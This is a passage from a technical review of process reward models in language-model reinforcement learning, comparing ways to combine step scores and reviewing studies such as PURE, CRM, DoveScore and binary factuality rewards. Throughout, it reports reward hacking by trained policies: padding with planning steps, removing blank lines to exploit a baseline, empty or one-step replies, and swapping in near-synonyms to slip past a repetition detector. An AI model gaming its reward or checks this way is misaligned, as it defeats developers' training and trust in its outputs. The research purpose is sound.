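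Existing training software adds up rewards, and PURE leaves that code alone. It changes the scores before the software adds them:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)].

The fraction is each step's weight. The weights add up to 1, and the step with the lowest score gets the largest weight. The temperature T controls how strongly the worst step dominates. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1 in most runs.

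Suppose a solution has three steps with scores 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5 (the PRM can give negative scores to bad steps). With T = 0.1, the middle step's weight is about 0.99998.

| Step | Score | Return under a sum | Transformed score | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The sum rewards the first step with 0.7 even though the solution goes wrong right after it. It also barely penalizes the mistake, because the good score on step 3 offsets most of the penalty.

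When the step scores are close together, the transformed total only roughly matches the lowest one. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, it is about 0.84 instead of 0.8. Adding a hundred more steps at 0.95 raises it to about 0.94, so padding can still increase the total slightly. But the total can never exceed the highest step score, whereas those hundred steps would add 95 to the plain sum.

In a real training example from the paper, the first three steps of a nine-step solution plan the work and the other six attempt it, with several mistakes. Before any comparison with other answers, the sum gives the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gives all six working steps negative returns. Training on the sum makes the policy more likely to plan and less likely to calculate. The minimum form, with T = 1, gives every step a negative return between −0.05 and −0.32, with the largest penalty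 on the first wrong step.

### Results with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues published, then used it to train three policies on about 8,000 competition problems. Some runs used only the PRM's scores, while others added a reward for correct final answers on a random tenth of the problems.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed returns collapsed at step 25, both with PRM scores alone and with the added answers. By step 80, these policies averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from the starting model's 39.5%. With the minimum form, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved versions averaged 49.3% with PRM scores alone and 53.3% with the added answers, compared with 48.3% for a policy rewarded only for final answers on all the problems.

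The gap between the sum and the minimum is too large to dismiss, but the differences among the successful runs are less certain. The five scores behind the 49.3% actually average 48.3%, the same as for final answers alone. Most of the 53.3% policy's lead comes from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two policies scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three averaged about 45% to 46%. The added answers did help with the two other starting models, by 2 and 3 points. Training with PRM scores was also faster, reaching the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the steps it took with final-answer rewards.

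It is also unclear how much of the collapse came from adding the scores and how much from the size of the totals. A sum over ten good steps is about ten times their minimum, so it has more weight relative to the reward for correct answers and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Cheng and colleagues give the narrower range of returns as one reason training with the minimum is stable. A run with the sum scaled down to the same range would have separated the two explanations.

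In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, an intermediate approximation to the minimum worked best. The policy averaged 45.6% with T = 0.1, compared with 42.8% for both T = 0.01, which is closer to the exact minimum, and T = 1.

### How policies got round the new rule

Cheng and colleagues attribute the policy's tendency to plan without solving to summing rewards. In one example, the problem is to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The policy writes seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" but never computes anything.

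Other failures appeared with the minimum, including one caused by the baseline, the average reward of other answers to the same question, which the algorithm subtracts to see whether an answer did better than usual. An early version subtracted an average once for every step. Suppose two answers each total 0.8 and the baseline is 0.1 per step. An answer with eight steps gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, while an answer with one step gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The software split steps at blank lines, so the policy learned to write whole solutions without them. One of these solutions, on the length of a line in a triangle, reaches √545 when the correct answer is 30. The PRM gave the whole solution a single score instead of checking each step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum answer length instead of the actual one.

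They found no such fix for empty replies. When trained on PRM scores alone, the policy eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at training step 270, when the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every PRM-only run ended in reward hacking.

The PRM in these runs is causal, like a typical PRM, meaning that a step's score can't depend on anything that comes later. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a solution could still follow it. The PRM must give that opening the same score whether the policy goes on to solve the problem or stops there. The minimum encourages the policy to stop, because further steps can lower it but not raise it.

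Cheng and colleagues call this failure inevitable with the current architecture of such PRMs. That may be too strong, since a model that reads from left to right can still score a finished answer if the score comes after a marker that the answer has ended. This PRM gave no score at a point where its input showed that nothing followed. Their remedy was to reward correct final answers on some of the problems, and they suggest PRMs that write out their evaluations as another possible remedy.

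Repetition also returned in a run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined the minimum with final-answer rewards but doubled the PRM scores. Training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that still reached the correct answer, and the answer checker gave them full marks. The team tried treating solutions as wrong whenever a program detected repeated text, but the policy switched to near-synonyms that the program missed. The PRM didn't penalize the repetition either, because its training data contained no such patterns. Taking the minimum can't penalize a repeated step that scores as well as the original, so penalizing repetition in this run would have required a better scorer or another reward.

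### Reruns of the minimum form

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran the PURE software with different PRMs, using three random seeds for each experiment. They trained one PRM on the same human labels but from a different language model, and training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, compared with 270 in the original study. Adding answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent reward hacking on any of the three starting models, and in one run the hacking began earlier than without them. The policies eventually wrote replies such as two line breaks, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

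Their other PRM learned without human labels or known answers, using the probabilities that a language model assigned to each possible position of the first mistake. With this PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training with no sign of reward hacking. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached 82.9% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 80.1% with final-answer rewards.

On the more general Qwen2.5-7B, however, the policy began to exploit this PRM after about 100 training steps by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and received a score of 0.99. That score is reasonable for the step but far too high for the answer, which never solves for n.

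To find out what made the unlabelled PRM harder to exploit, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method on step labels that the unlabelled PRM had produced. The empty replies disappeared, and the policy instead put a full solution into one long step. They conclude that the pattern of labels, more than the training method, determines which kind of hacking occurs. None of the runs used a sum, so the researchers don't test whether the minimum is better, but they do show that how long the minimum works depends heavily on the PRM.

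PURE also deteriorated in *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which trained models to write code for React, a library for building web interfaces. The share of the PURE-trained model's programs that compiled fell from about 84% to 61% after training step 70. The paper suggests that PURE's way of combining process rewards is unbounded and therefore unstable. That explanation doesn't fit PURE's formula, in which the weights add up to 1 and the total stays within the range of the step scores.

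### Other rules and their loopholes

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules on one type of task. A 7-billion-parameter model received a faulty program and had to write an input that would make the program fail, along with the output a correct program would give. Every rule in the table used the same PRM and added its scores to a reward for the finished test. The results are percentages of 437 tasks where the model got both the input and the output right.

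| How the PRM scores entered the reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Not used | 25.2 |
| Last step's score | 23.8 |
| Mean | 24.7 |
| Product | 25.9 |
| Minimum | 26.8 |
| Separate credit for each step | 27.7 |

Taking the minimum worked best of the four rules for combining the scores into one number, but it beat not using the PRM by only seven tasks. The solutions also follow a few set stages (analyse the bug, design the test, predict the output), which left the policy little room to pad them, so the comparison can't show whether the minimum prevents padding.

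The method in the last row doesn't combine the stages' scores. Each stage gets the reward for the finished test plus its own PRM score, and the algorithm compares it with the same stage in other attempts. Gan and colleagues add the PRM score only when the test succeeds on both counts, so a policy can't make up for a failed test with reasoning that scores well. This is close to the credit Delta gives each step, but the condition is stricter. The method beat the minimum by four tasks.

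Policies can exploit an average too. In one version of the reward in *ScalePRM*, 40% came from the share of steps that the PRM marked correct and 60% from its verdict on the whole solution. Policies learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, its share is 75%. Splitting each correct step into three raises the share to 90% without improving the mathematics. This version did worse than the other three tested, including one that used only the verdict on the whole solution.

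Another version gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps. Without an extra penalty, policies put the whole solution into a single step, which earned the full point at once instead of a fraction per step. Both exploits depend on the policy being free to choose where each step ends.

The minimum also penalizes sound steps that come before a mistake. In the three-step example, the first step scored 0.8 but received a return of −0.6. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives such steps partial credit instead. It uses the PRM only to find the first mistake, defined as the first step that scores below 0.8. A correct solution receives 1 throughout. In an incorrect one, the text before the mistake receives 0.5 and the rest receives 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group average. Before that subtraction, the first step in the three-step example would receive 0.5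 and the other two 0.

Their reason is that failed solutions often start well. Among 3,000 incorrect solutions from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. The team also sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 hard competition questions. For eight questions, every attempt failed, but the model reached the right answer when it continued from at least one correct opening. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model made 32 further attempts from each opening, and the same number of fresh attempts might also have produced some successes.

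The training results are more convincing. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the method beat final-answer rewards on all three models tested, by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Mixing in the mean PRM score did worse than final-answer rewards on all three. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with the minimum.

Rewarding the entire correct opening led to step-splitting again. A policy could split a large step that contained a mistake, so that more of its text came before the mistake and earned reward. The team then withheld the reward from the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the question prompt. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy, though the team acknowledges that the length of the cut has no principled basis.

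A developer can also phase out process rewards before the policy learns to exploit them, so that they need to be reliable only early in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned process rewards for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage, and a reward for the result. When the weight on the process rewards stayed fixed, the agent kept gathering evidence and often never delivered a result. The system cut off 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. Reducing that weight to zero between the 20th and 30th training updates reduced the problem and preserved the good habits.

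## The case for showing the scorer the rest of the answer

Other researchers would still score pieces and sum the scores, but let the scorer see more than one piece at a time. Their best argument is the telescoping identity, which shows that if each score measures what a piece adds to the pieces before it, the sum equals the value of the whole answer. On this view, the problem comes from scoring pieces without context rather than from adding the scores.

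### Putting context back into a claim

The lightest version, decontextualization, changes only the wording of the claim so that it makes sense on its own, by replacing pronouns, completing names or adding background. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DNDSCORE* that this rewriting can add too much. In their example, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The checker now has to judge whether Tarantino worked in the 1930s, although the original claim was only that he directed.

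Their method, DnDScore, gives the checker both versions. It judges the short claim and uses the rewritten one as background. The team tested this on machine-written biographies, with a 7-billion-parameter checker from FActScore:

| What the checker received | Claims it supported (%) |
|---|---|
| Short claim | 35.9 |
| Rewritten claim | 47.7 |
| Short claim, with the rewritten one as background | 51.6 |

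Replacing the short claims with rewritten ones changed 19.11% of the verdicts, and about five in six of those changes were from false to true. DnDScore changed 16.97%, nearly all in the same direction. So the checker without context had mostly been rejecting claims it couldn't interpret. For example, it could not confirm that "she" had appeared in several television series until the claim named Susan Sarandon. This defect is nearly the opposite of the one at issue here, in which bad answers get good scores.

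The team also had no human verdicts to compare with, so some of the changes may be new mistakes. This seems to have happened in one of its own examples, where the checker rejected "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" but accepted a version that also called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law. In another example, a true claim about the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera failed because the rewriting had given him another wrestler's name. DnDScore passed that claim because the checker only had to judge the short version.

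This kind of context would help with the self-contradictory warfarin answer, because its last sentence is false once the claim includes the fact that the user takes warfarin. But the paraphrases in the repetitive answer and the five claims in the misleading one are still true with their context attached, so a checker that uses context only to interpret each claim will pass them.

Splitting also discards the words that connect claims, such as "because" and "after". In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter splitter to look for these connections first. It reads the question and two sentences on either side of the one being split, rewrites that sentence to stand alone, lists any causal or temporal relations its meaning depends on, and then writes the claims. Averaged over six test settings, verification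 with this splitter scored 71.75 on macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight, compared with 69.76 for VeriScore's prompt on the same base model. The new prompt without the training scored about 69.2, so the gain came from training, and the experiment doesn't show that listing the relations helped.

### Checking the order of events

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues built in response to their MontageLie benchmark, scores a relation directly. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. It checks each fact against the source, then sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text. The score is

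DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D,

where α is the share of facts that are events, S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, and S_EO is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two orders. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptive facts, all correct, and a shuffle degree of 0.35. It scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.72, while its factual precision is 1.

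On MontageLie, this raised the AUC-ROC from FActScore's 50.45 to 65.25 with the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. The AUC-ROC ranged from 69.06 on the easy lies to 57.87 on the extreme ones, as expected from a method that responds to order. With a perfect checker and sorter, every accurate summary would score 1 and every lie less than 1, so most of the remaining gap must come from errors in those components. Zheng and colleagues say the sorter most needs work.

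However, GPT-4o-mini reached 64.23 by reading the whole summary and giving it one score. The splitting, checking and sorting gained one point over that. DoveScore also does not fit this view well, because its checker still judges each event alone and the improvement comes from an extra score for the list as a whole.

### Claims that need other claims

In a proof or calculation, a true claim can be useless because the answer never establishes what it rests on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which claim-by-claim filtering causes this. An earlier method deleted low-confidence claims from a solution about points on a straight line. It removed one of two expressions for the slope but kept the step that begins "Setting these equal gives".

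Their alternative, coherent factuality, applies to an ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₙ. The list is coherently factual if every yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. The method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. It gives each claim a risk score based on how often the claim appears in five other answers to the same question. It then deletes the claims whose scores are above a threshold, along with everything that depends on them.

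Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a cut-off with a known error rate, supplies the threshold. With n labelled examples and a tolerated error rate α,

1 − α ≤ Pr(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Both bounds assume that the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones. Only the upper bound also requires sound graphs. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) repeats this point when it applies the theorem to scientific text.

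On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When GPT models completed fragments it had filtered at α = 0.05, their error rate was 10%, compared with 26% for fragments from the claim-by-claim filter and 28% for answers written from scratch.

This is the clearest case in which scoring claims together works better than scoring them separately, but it covers only one kind of dependence between claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for FActScore's biographies and got nonsensical results, including loops, because facts about a person's life mostly don't follow from each other. Their definition of coherent factuality also doesn't require relevance, and if an answer meets it, so does any opening part of that answer. The incomplete and misleading warfarin answers would therefore pass. The repetitive one would too,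 because a paraphrase is easy to deduce from the claim it paraphrases.

### Conditional Reward Modeling

For reasoning steps, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive step scores that add up to a judgment of the finished solution. Let z be the first step at which a solution enters a wrong state, one from which it can no longer reach the right answer. If that never happens, z is greater than the number of steps, T. For each step, the reward model estimates

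h(t) = Pr(z = t | z ≥ t),

the probability that step t ruins the solution, given that no earlier step has. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the solution is still sound after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t)),

and S(T) is the probability that the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues use log S(t) as the potential and reward each step with the change in it:

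r(t) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t)).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to log S(T). Suppose four steps have h = 0.05, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.10. Their rewards are about −0.05, −0.02, −0.69 and −0.11. The total is −0.87, which is the logarithm of 0.42, the product of 0.95, 0.98, 0.50 and 0.90. The third step receives most of the penalty.

Training uses solutions with a label for the final answer and, for wrong solutions, the position z of the first error. On a correct solution, the model learns to raise S(T). On a wrong one, it learns to lower S(T) and to raise the probability that the first error falls at z, which is h(z) · (1 − h(1)) · … · (1 − h(z − 1)).

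A typical process reward model (PRM) reads the question and the earlier steps, just as Zhang and colleagues' model does, so their statement that most PRMs assess steps in isolation is misleading about the input. Lightman and colleagues had also already multiplied step scores to rank solutions. Zhang and colleagues' method differs in its training, which makes the scores fit together as conditional probabilities, and in its use of the logarithm, which keeps every reward at or below zero so that padding can't add reward. They also appeal to the theorem on potential-based shaping, but that theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking given by an original reward. When the policy gets no separate reward for correct answers, there is no such ranking to preserve, and the policy maximizes the model's estimate that the whole solution is right.

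The benefit is small for choosing among finished solutions. With 128 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems, the new model picked a correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. With eight candidates, the ordinary PRM did better, 54.2% to 53.0%.

The difference in reinforcement learning is much larger. The table gives the paper's average results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all six mathematics benchmarks and on the three largest. CRM stands for Conditional Reward Modeling.

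| Reward used in training | All six | Three largest |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary PRM, logarithms of the scores | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| PURE (the minimum form), no final answers | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| CRM without the logarithm, 1 − h(t) | 36.8 | 45.5 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| CRM + final answer | 49.7 | 55.2 |

With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose while the policy filled its answers with repeated phrases and its accuracy fell. CRM avoided this without using any correct answers during the policy's training. Its lead over final-answer rewards is less secure, because much of it comes from AIME24, a set of 30 problems, of which the policy solved 13 when trained with CRM and 9 when trained with final-answer rewards. Adding final-answer rewards to CRM lowered the count to 10, which suggests a good deal of noise.

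The two variants in the table matter more for the argument. One takes logarithms of the ordinary PRM's scores, which makes their sum the logarithm of a product, and it didn't help. The other sums 1 − h(t), which keeps the new scorer and its full context but drops the logarithm, and it also failed. The second failure fits the telescoping identity, which requires each score to measure what the step adds. A flawless step leaves S(t) unchanged, so it should score 0, but 1 − h(t) gives it 1. Something else must also have contributed, because a sum of positive scores should encourage longer solutions, and in both variants they became shorter.

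CRM's rewards also barely penalize a policy that writes one sound step and stops, because S(1) reflects only that the solution hasn't gone wrong yet. Gadetsky and colleagues saw a policy do this under the minimum form. It didn't happen in these runs, but the formula allows it.

### Context that a scorer has but doesn't use

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures how well PRMs use the earlier steps they can see. Song, Su and colleagues took correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset and had GPT-4o insert one kind of fault into each. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 problems and found over 92% of those changes valid. Four of the benchmark's categories concern relations between steps: unnecessary steps, circular reasoning (in the words of *R-PRM* (2025), "conclusions are reintroduced as premises"), contradictions, and missing premises. The score combines accuracy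 on faulty steps with overall accuracy, and random guessing gets 50.

| Scorer | Redundancy | Circularity | Contradiction | Missing premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| 14 open PRMs, average | 50.5 | 52.9 | 58.1 | 54.4 |
| 7 open language models, average | 51.0 | 50.1 | 61.2 | 51.2 |
| 4 proprietary language models, average | 64.6 | 62.0 | 68.6 | 61.6 |

The 14 PRMs did about as well as chance at detecting redundancy. The one Cheng and colleagues trained for PURE scored 49.2, which is consistent with their longest run, where the policy turned to repetition and the PRM didn't penalize it. Some PRMs approved nearly every step, and two of these were right on about 95% of the good steps but only 17% of the faulty ones.

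Across seven PRMs, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between the PRMBench score and accuracy in picking the best of eight solutions. A scorer can therefore select solutions well and still miss the faults a policy would exploit. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones probably do better. Researchers still use the categories, for instance in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

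Having the scorer write out its reasoning has had mixed results. A Gemini 2.0 model that reasons at length before answering had the highest score on redundancy, 68.5, but an ordinary Gemini 2.0 model scored 67.2. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored lower than both, at 65.6 and 63.0, though on a smaller sample. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.9, far below guessing. PRMs built to write an analysis of each step, such as *R-PRM* and GenPRM, also cost more to run, and they don't always select better solutions. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 16 candidates, R-PRM picked a correct solution 51.2% of the time and GenPRM 55.2%, compared with 56.4% for CRM. The models had different training data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of writing an analysis.

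### Less context, better chosen

More context isn't always better. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had language models check each step of a solution against its premises alone. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The procedure has four stages:

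1. Find the premises of each step.
2. Check the step's arithmetic with no context at all.
3. Check whether the step follows from its premises.
4. Trace the links backwards and flag any sound step that rests on a faulty one.

Showing the model only the relevant earlier steps identified errors more accurately than showing it all of them, by 6 to 16 percentage points. The authors attribute this to irrelevant text distracting the checker. The fourth stage also distinguishes steps that introduce an error from steps that reason correctly from an earlier one, which most PRM labels do not. If step 3 miscalculates a length and step 5 correctly squares it, a policy should arguably not receive the same penalty for both.

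The risk moves to the first stage, because a checker can't use a premise the model missed. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of the premises, though between a fifth and a third of the steps it listed weren't premises. Wrongly including those steps only brings back some of the distraction.

### What pairwise checks cost and miss

Many of these relations seem checkable two pieces at a time, such as whether one claim contradicts another or whether one step supports another. The number of pairs among n pieces grows roughly as n², so an answer with 40 claims needs 780 checks for contradiction. Core checks entailment in both directions, which doubles the number. To avoid checking every pair, Zheng and colleagues had DoveScore sort the full list of events at once.

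Pairwise checks can also be less accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues compared asking for all of a step's premises in one query with asking about each earlier step separately, which takes 190 queries for a 20-step solution. Asking separately lowered GPT-4o's F1 score for finding premises from 91.5 to 85.6 on correct solutions, and GPT-4o-mini's from 78.6 to 54.6 on solutions with synthetic errors. A likely reason is that some premises support a step only in combination. In the even-and-odd proof, neither case supports the conclusion alone, so a model that considers only one of them could reasonably answer that it isn't a premise.

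Some faults don't appear in any pair of claims. Suppose an answer tells a patient that each tablet contains 400 mg, to take one in the morning and one in the evening, and not to exceed 600 mg a day. Any two of these statements are compatible, but the patient can't follow all three. Checking every group of three among 40 claims takes 9,880 queries, and some contradictions involve even more claims. In the 100-ticket lottery, any 99 of the claims that a ticket will lose can be true together, but not all 100. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found a related limit in their graphs. When a claim follows from either of two others, ordinary arrows can't represent this uniquely, and the graph would need links that join more than two claims. None of these checks can detect an omission, because the missing claim isn't in any group.

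Showing the scorer the rest of the answer creates a risk in training that doesn't arise when scoring existing text, because the policy writes the context. A confident remark elsewhere in the answer, such as "as the guidelines above confirm", can sway a checker that reads the surrounding sentences, though not one that sees each claim alone. If such remarks raise the scores of nearby claims, training will make them more common.

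A scorer can avoid listing pairs and triples by reading the entire answer before it judges each piece. The amount of text it reads still grows roughly as n², because it reads all n pieces once for each piece it judges. It also has everything it would need to judge the answer as a whole.

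## The case for judging the whole answer

The argument for judging the whole answer is that a scorer that has read all of it can score it directly, and only such a score can reflect how the parts fit together. On this view, developers should drop scores for individual parts, or at least keep them from overriding the score for the whole. The strongest evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the result.

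### Training on final results alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any scores for its reasoning. A program compared the model's final answers to math problems with the known answers and ran the model's code on test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. During training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions also grew longer, and the model more often rechecked its work and tried other approaches.

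The report lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
3. A PRM that is itself a trained model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

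The team found that PRMs ranked finished answers well, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small relative to the extra computation they required. The team reports no figures for these experiments and cautions that the failures don't prove PRMs can't work.

This is only partly evidence for judging whole answers. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek rejected every trained reward model, including those that score the finished answer, because policies can hack both kinds. The reward that worked is hard to fool, but it checks very little of the answer. In a mathematics problem, it checks only the final result, which is one line of the solution, so incoherent reasoning is penalized only when it leads to a wrong result. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. In early experiments with smaller models, longer answers became repetitive. To discourage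 language mixing in the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly lowered performance.

A single score also does little to show which parts of an answer earned it, and DeepSeek made up for this by training on many answers. R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in all.

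### One verdict on a long factual answer

A biography has no final result to check. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, nevertheless gave long factual answers a reward of either 1 or 0, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works as follows:

1. Before training, search the web using a reference answer to each question, and save up to ten pages.
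2. When the policy writes an answer, find the eight saved passages that best match it.
3. Give a verifier, the open model Qwen3-32B, the question, the whole answer and the passages, and ask it to look for contradictions between the answer and the passages.
4. Give the answer 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise.

They compared this with two other rewards: the share of claims that VeriScore marks as supported, and a model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of unsupported claims in long answers and the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model rates the general quality of replies.

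| Reward | Unsupported claims, 8B model | AlpacaEval, 8B model | Unsupported claims, 4B model | AlpacaEval, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 41.7 |
| Overall quality | 65.4 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 38.4 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 |

The binary reward reduced unsupported claims the most and did little or no harm to general quality. In biographies by the larger model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy trained on VeriScore tended to make vague, safe statements and true but irrelevant ones, as one would expect from a reward that averages over claims.

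The overall-quality reward also judges the whole answer, but it made the answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality score by only 0.1. Chen and colleagues also had the verifier rate the factuality of the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Judging the whole answer was therefore not enough, and the reward also needed a narrow question and an all-or-nothing verdict.

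It is less clear that the reward needed to consider the whole text at once. The binary reward differs from the VeriScore reward in three ways: it considers the whole text at once, it penalizes contradicted claims but not merely unsupported ones, and it gives no partial credit. The team tested a version of VeriScore that gave 1 to any answer scoring above 0.5, but such an answer can still contain many false claims. They also tested a version that averaged over uncontradicted claims. They didn't test the minimum rule, in which a claim-by-claim checker gives 1 only if no claim is contradicted. That rule might have done just as well.

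On the warfarin question, the verifier would probably catch the self-contradictory answer, because it reads the last sentence together with the question. The repetitive, incomplete and misleading answers contradict no source, so each would get 1, the same as the sound answer. So would a blank answer. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy from writing very little. When Chen and colleagues weakened that penalty in one experiment, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers.

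Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards again in *Only Say What You Know* and found almost no difference in F1@K averaged over five sets of questions.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

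The two studies are compatible, because Chen and colleagues found the largest gap in general quality, which F1@K doesn't measure. But the tie weakens the claim that giving one verdict on the whole text makes answers more factual.

The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own method, which uses local scores but not as a reward. VeriScore labels each step of a model's reasoning reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the model is trained to imitate the labelled reasoning and the new answer. The model can't raise its score by padding, because it imitates fixed examples. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5's editing, though.

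### Step scores that leave the ranking alone

Some researchers keep the step scores but prevent them from changing which answer is best. Forbes and colleagues do this by subtracting the answer's mean PRM score from the score of each step:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − (mean of F over the answer).

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so every answer gets a total bonus of zero and the outcome reward alone decides the ranking, as in potential-based shaping. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.7, so the adjusted scores are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. An algorithm that credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards gives the steps 0, −0.2 and −0.3. The weak last step still gets the largest penalty, but adding more steps can't raise the total. Forbes and colleagues' other method, ADOPS, lowers the bonus of wrong answers or raises that of right ones just enough that right answers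 still rank above wrong ones.

They tested both methods on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions, without training a policy. Each step was labeled 1 or −1, and 52.2% of the solutions reached the right answer. When the original step scores were added to the outcome reward, only 7.4% of all solutions were right and tied for the highest total on their question, while 3.2% were wrong and had the highest total. Delta's total depends only on the first step, so a wrong solution with a good first step can outrank a right one with a bad first step. Under Delta, 13.5% of all solutions were wrong and had the highest total. With either of the new methods, every right solution had the highest total and no wrong one did.

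That result makes the original scores look worse than they are, because a correct solution counted as a failure if another correct solution to the same question had a higher total. A developer may well want the better-reasoned of the two to score higher. The guarantee rules this out, so a concise correct solution gets the same total as a correct one that repeats itself for a page.

### Step scores as a last resort

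*VeriGate* restricts PRM scores to questions where the outcome reward provides no information. It builds on GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same score, and the policy learns nothing from the outcome reward. When each answer has a 5% chance of being correct and the group has eight answers, all eight are wrong 66% of the time.

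If the group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate ignores the PRM. If all the answers are right, it also leaves the PRM out. If all are wrong, it credits step j with the PRM scores from that step onwards,

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S,

where S is the number of steps. It then subtracts the average of these values over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation.

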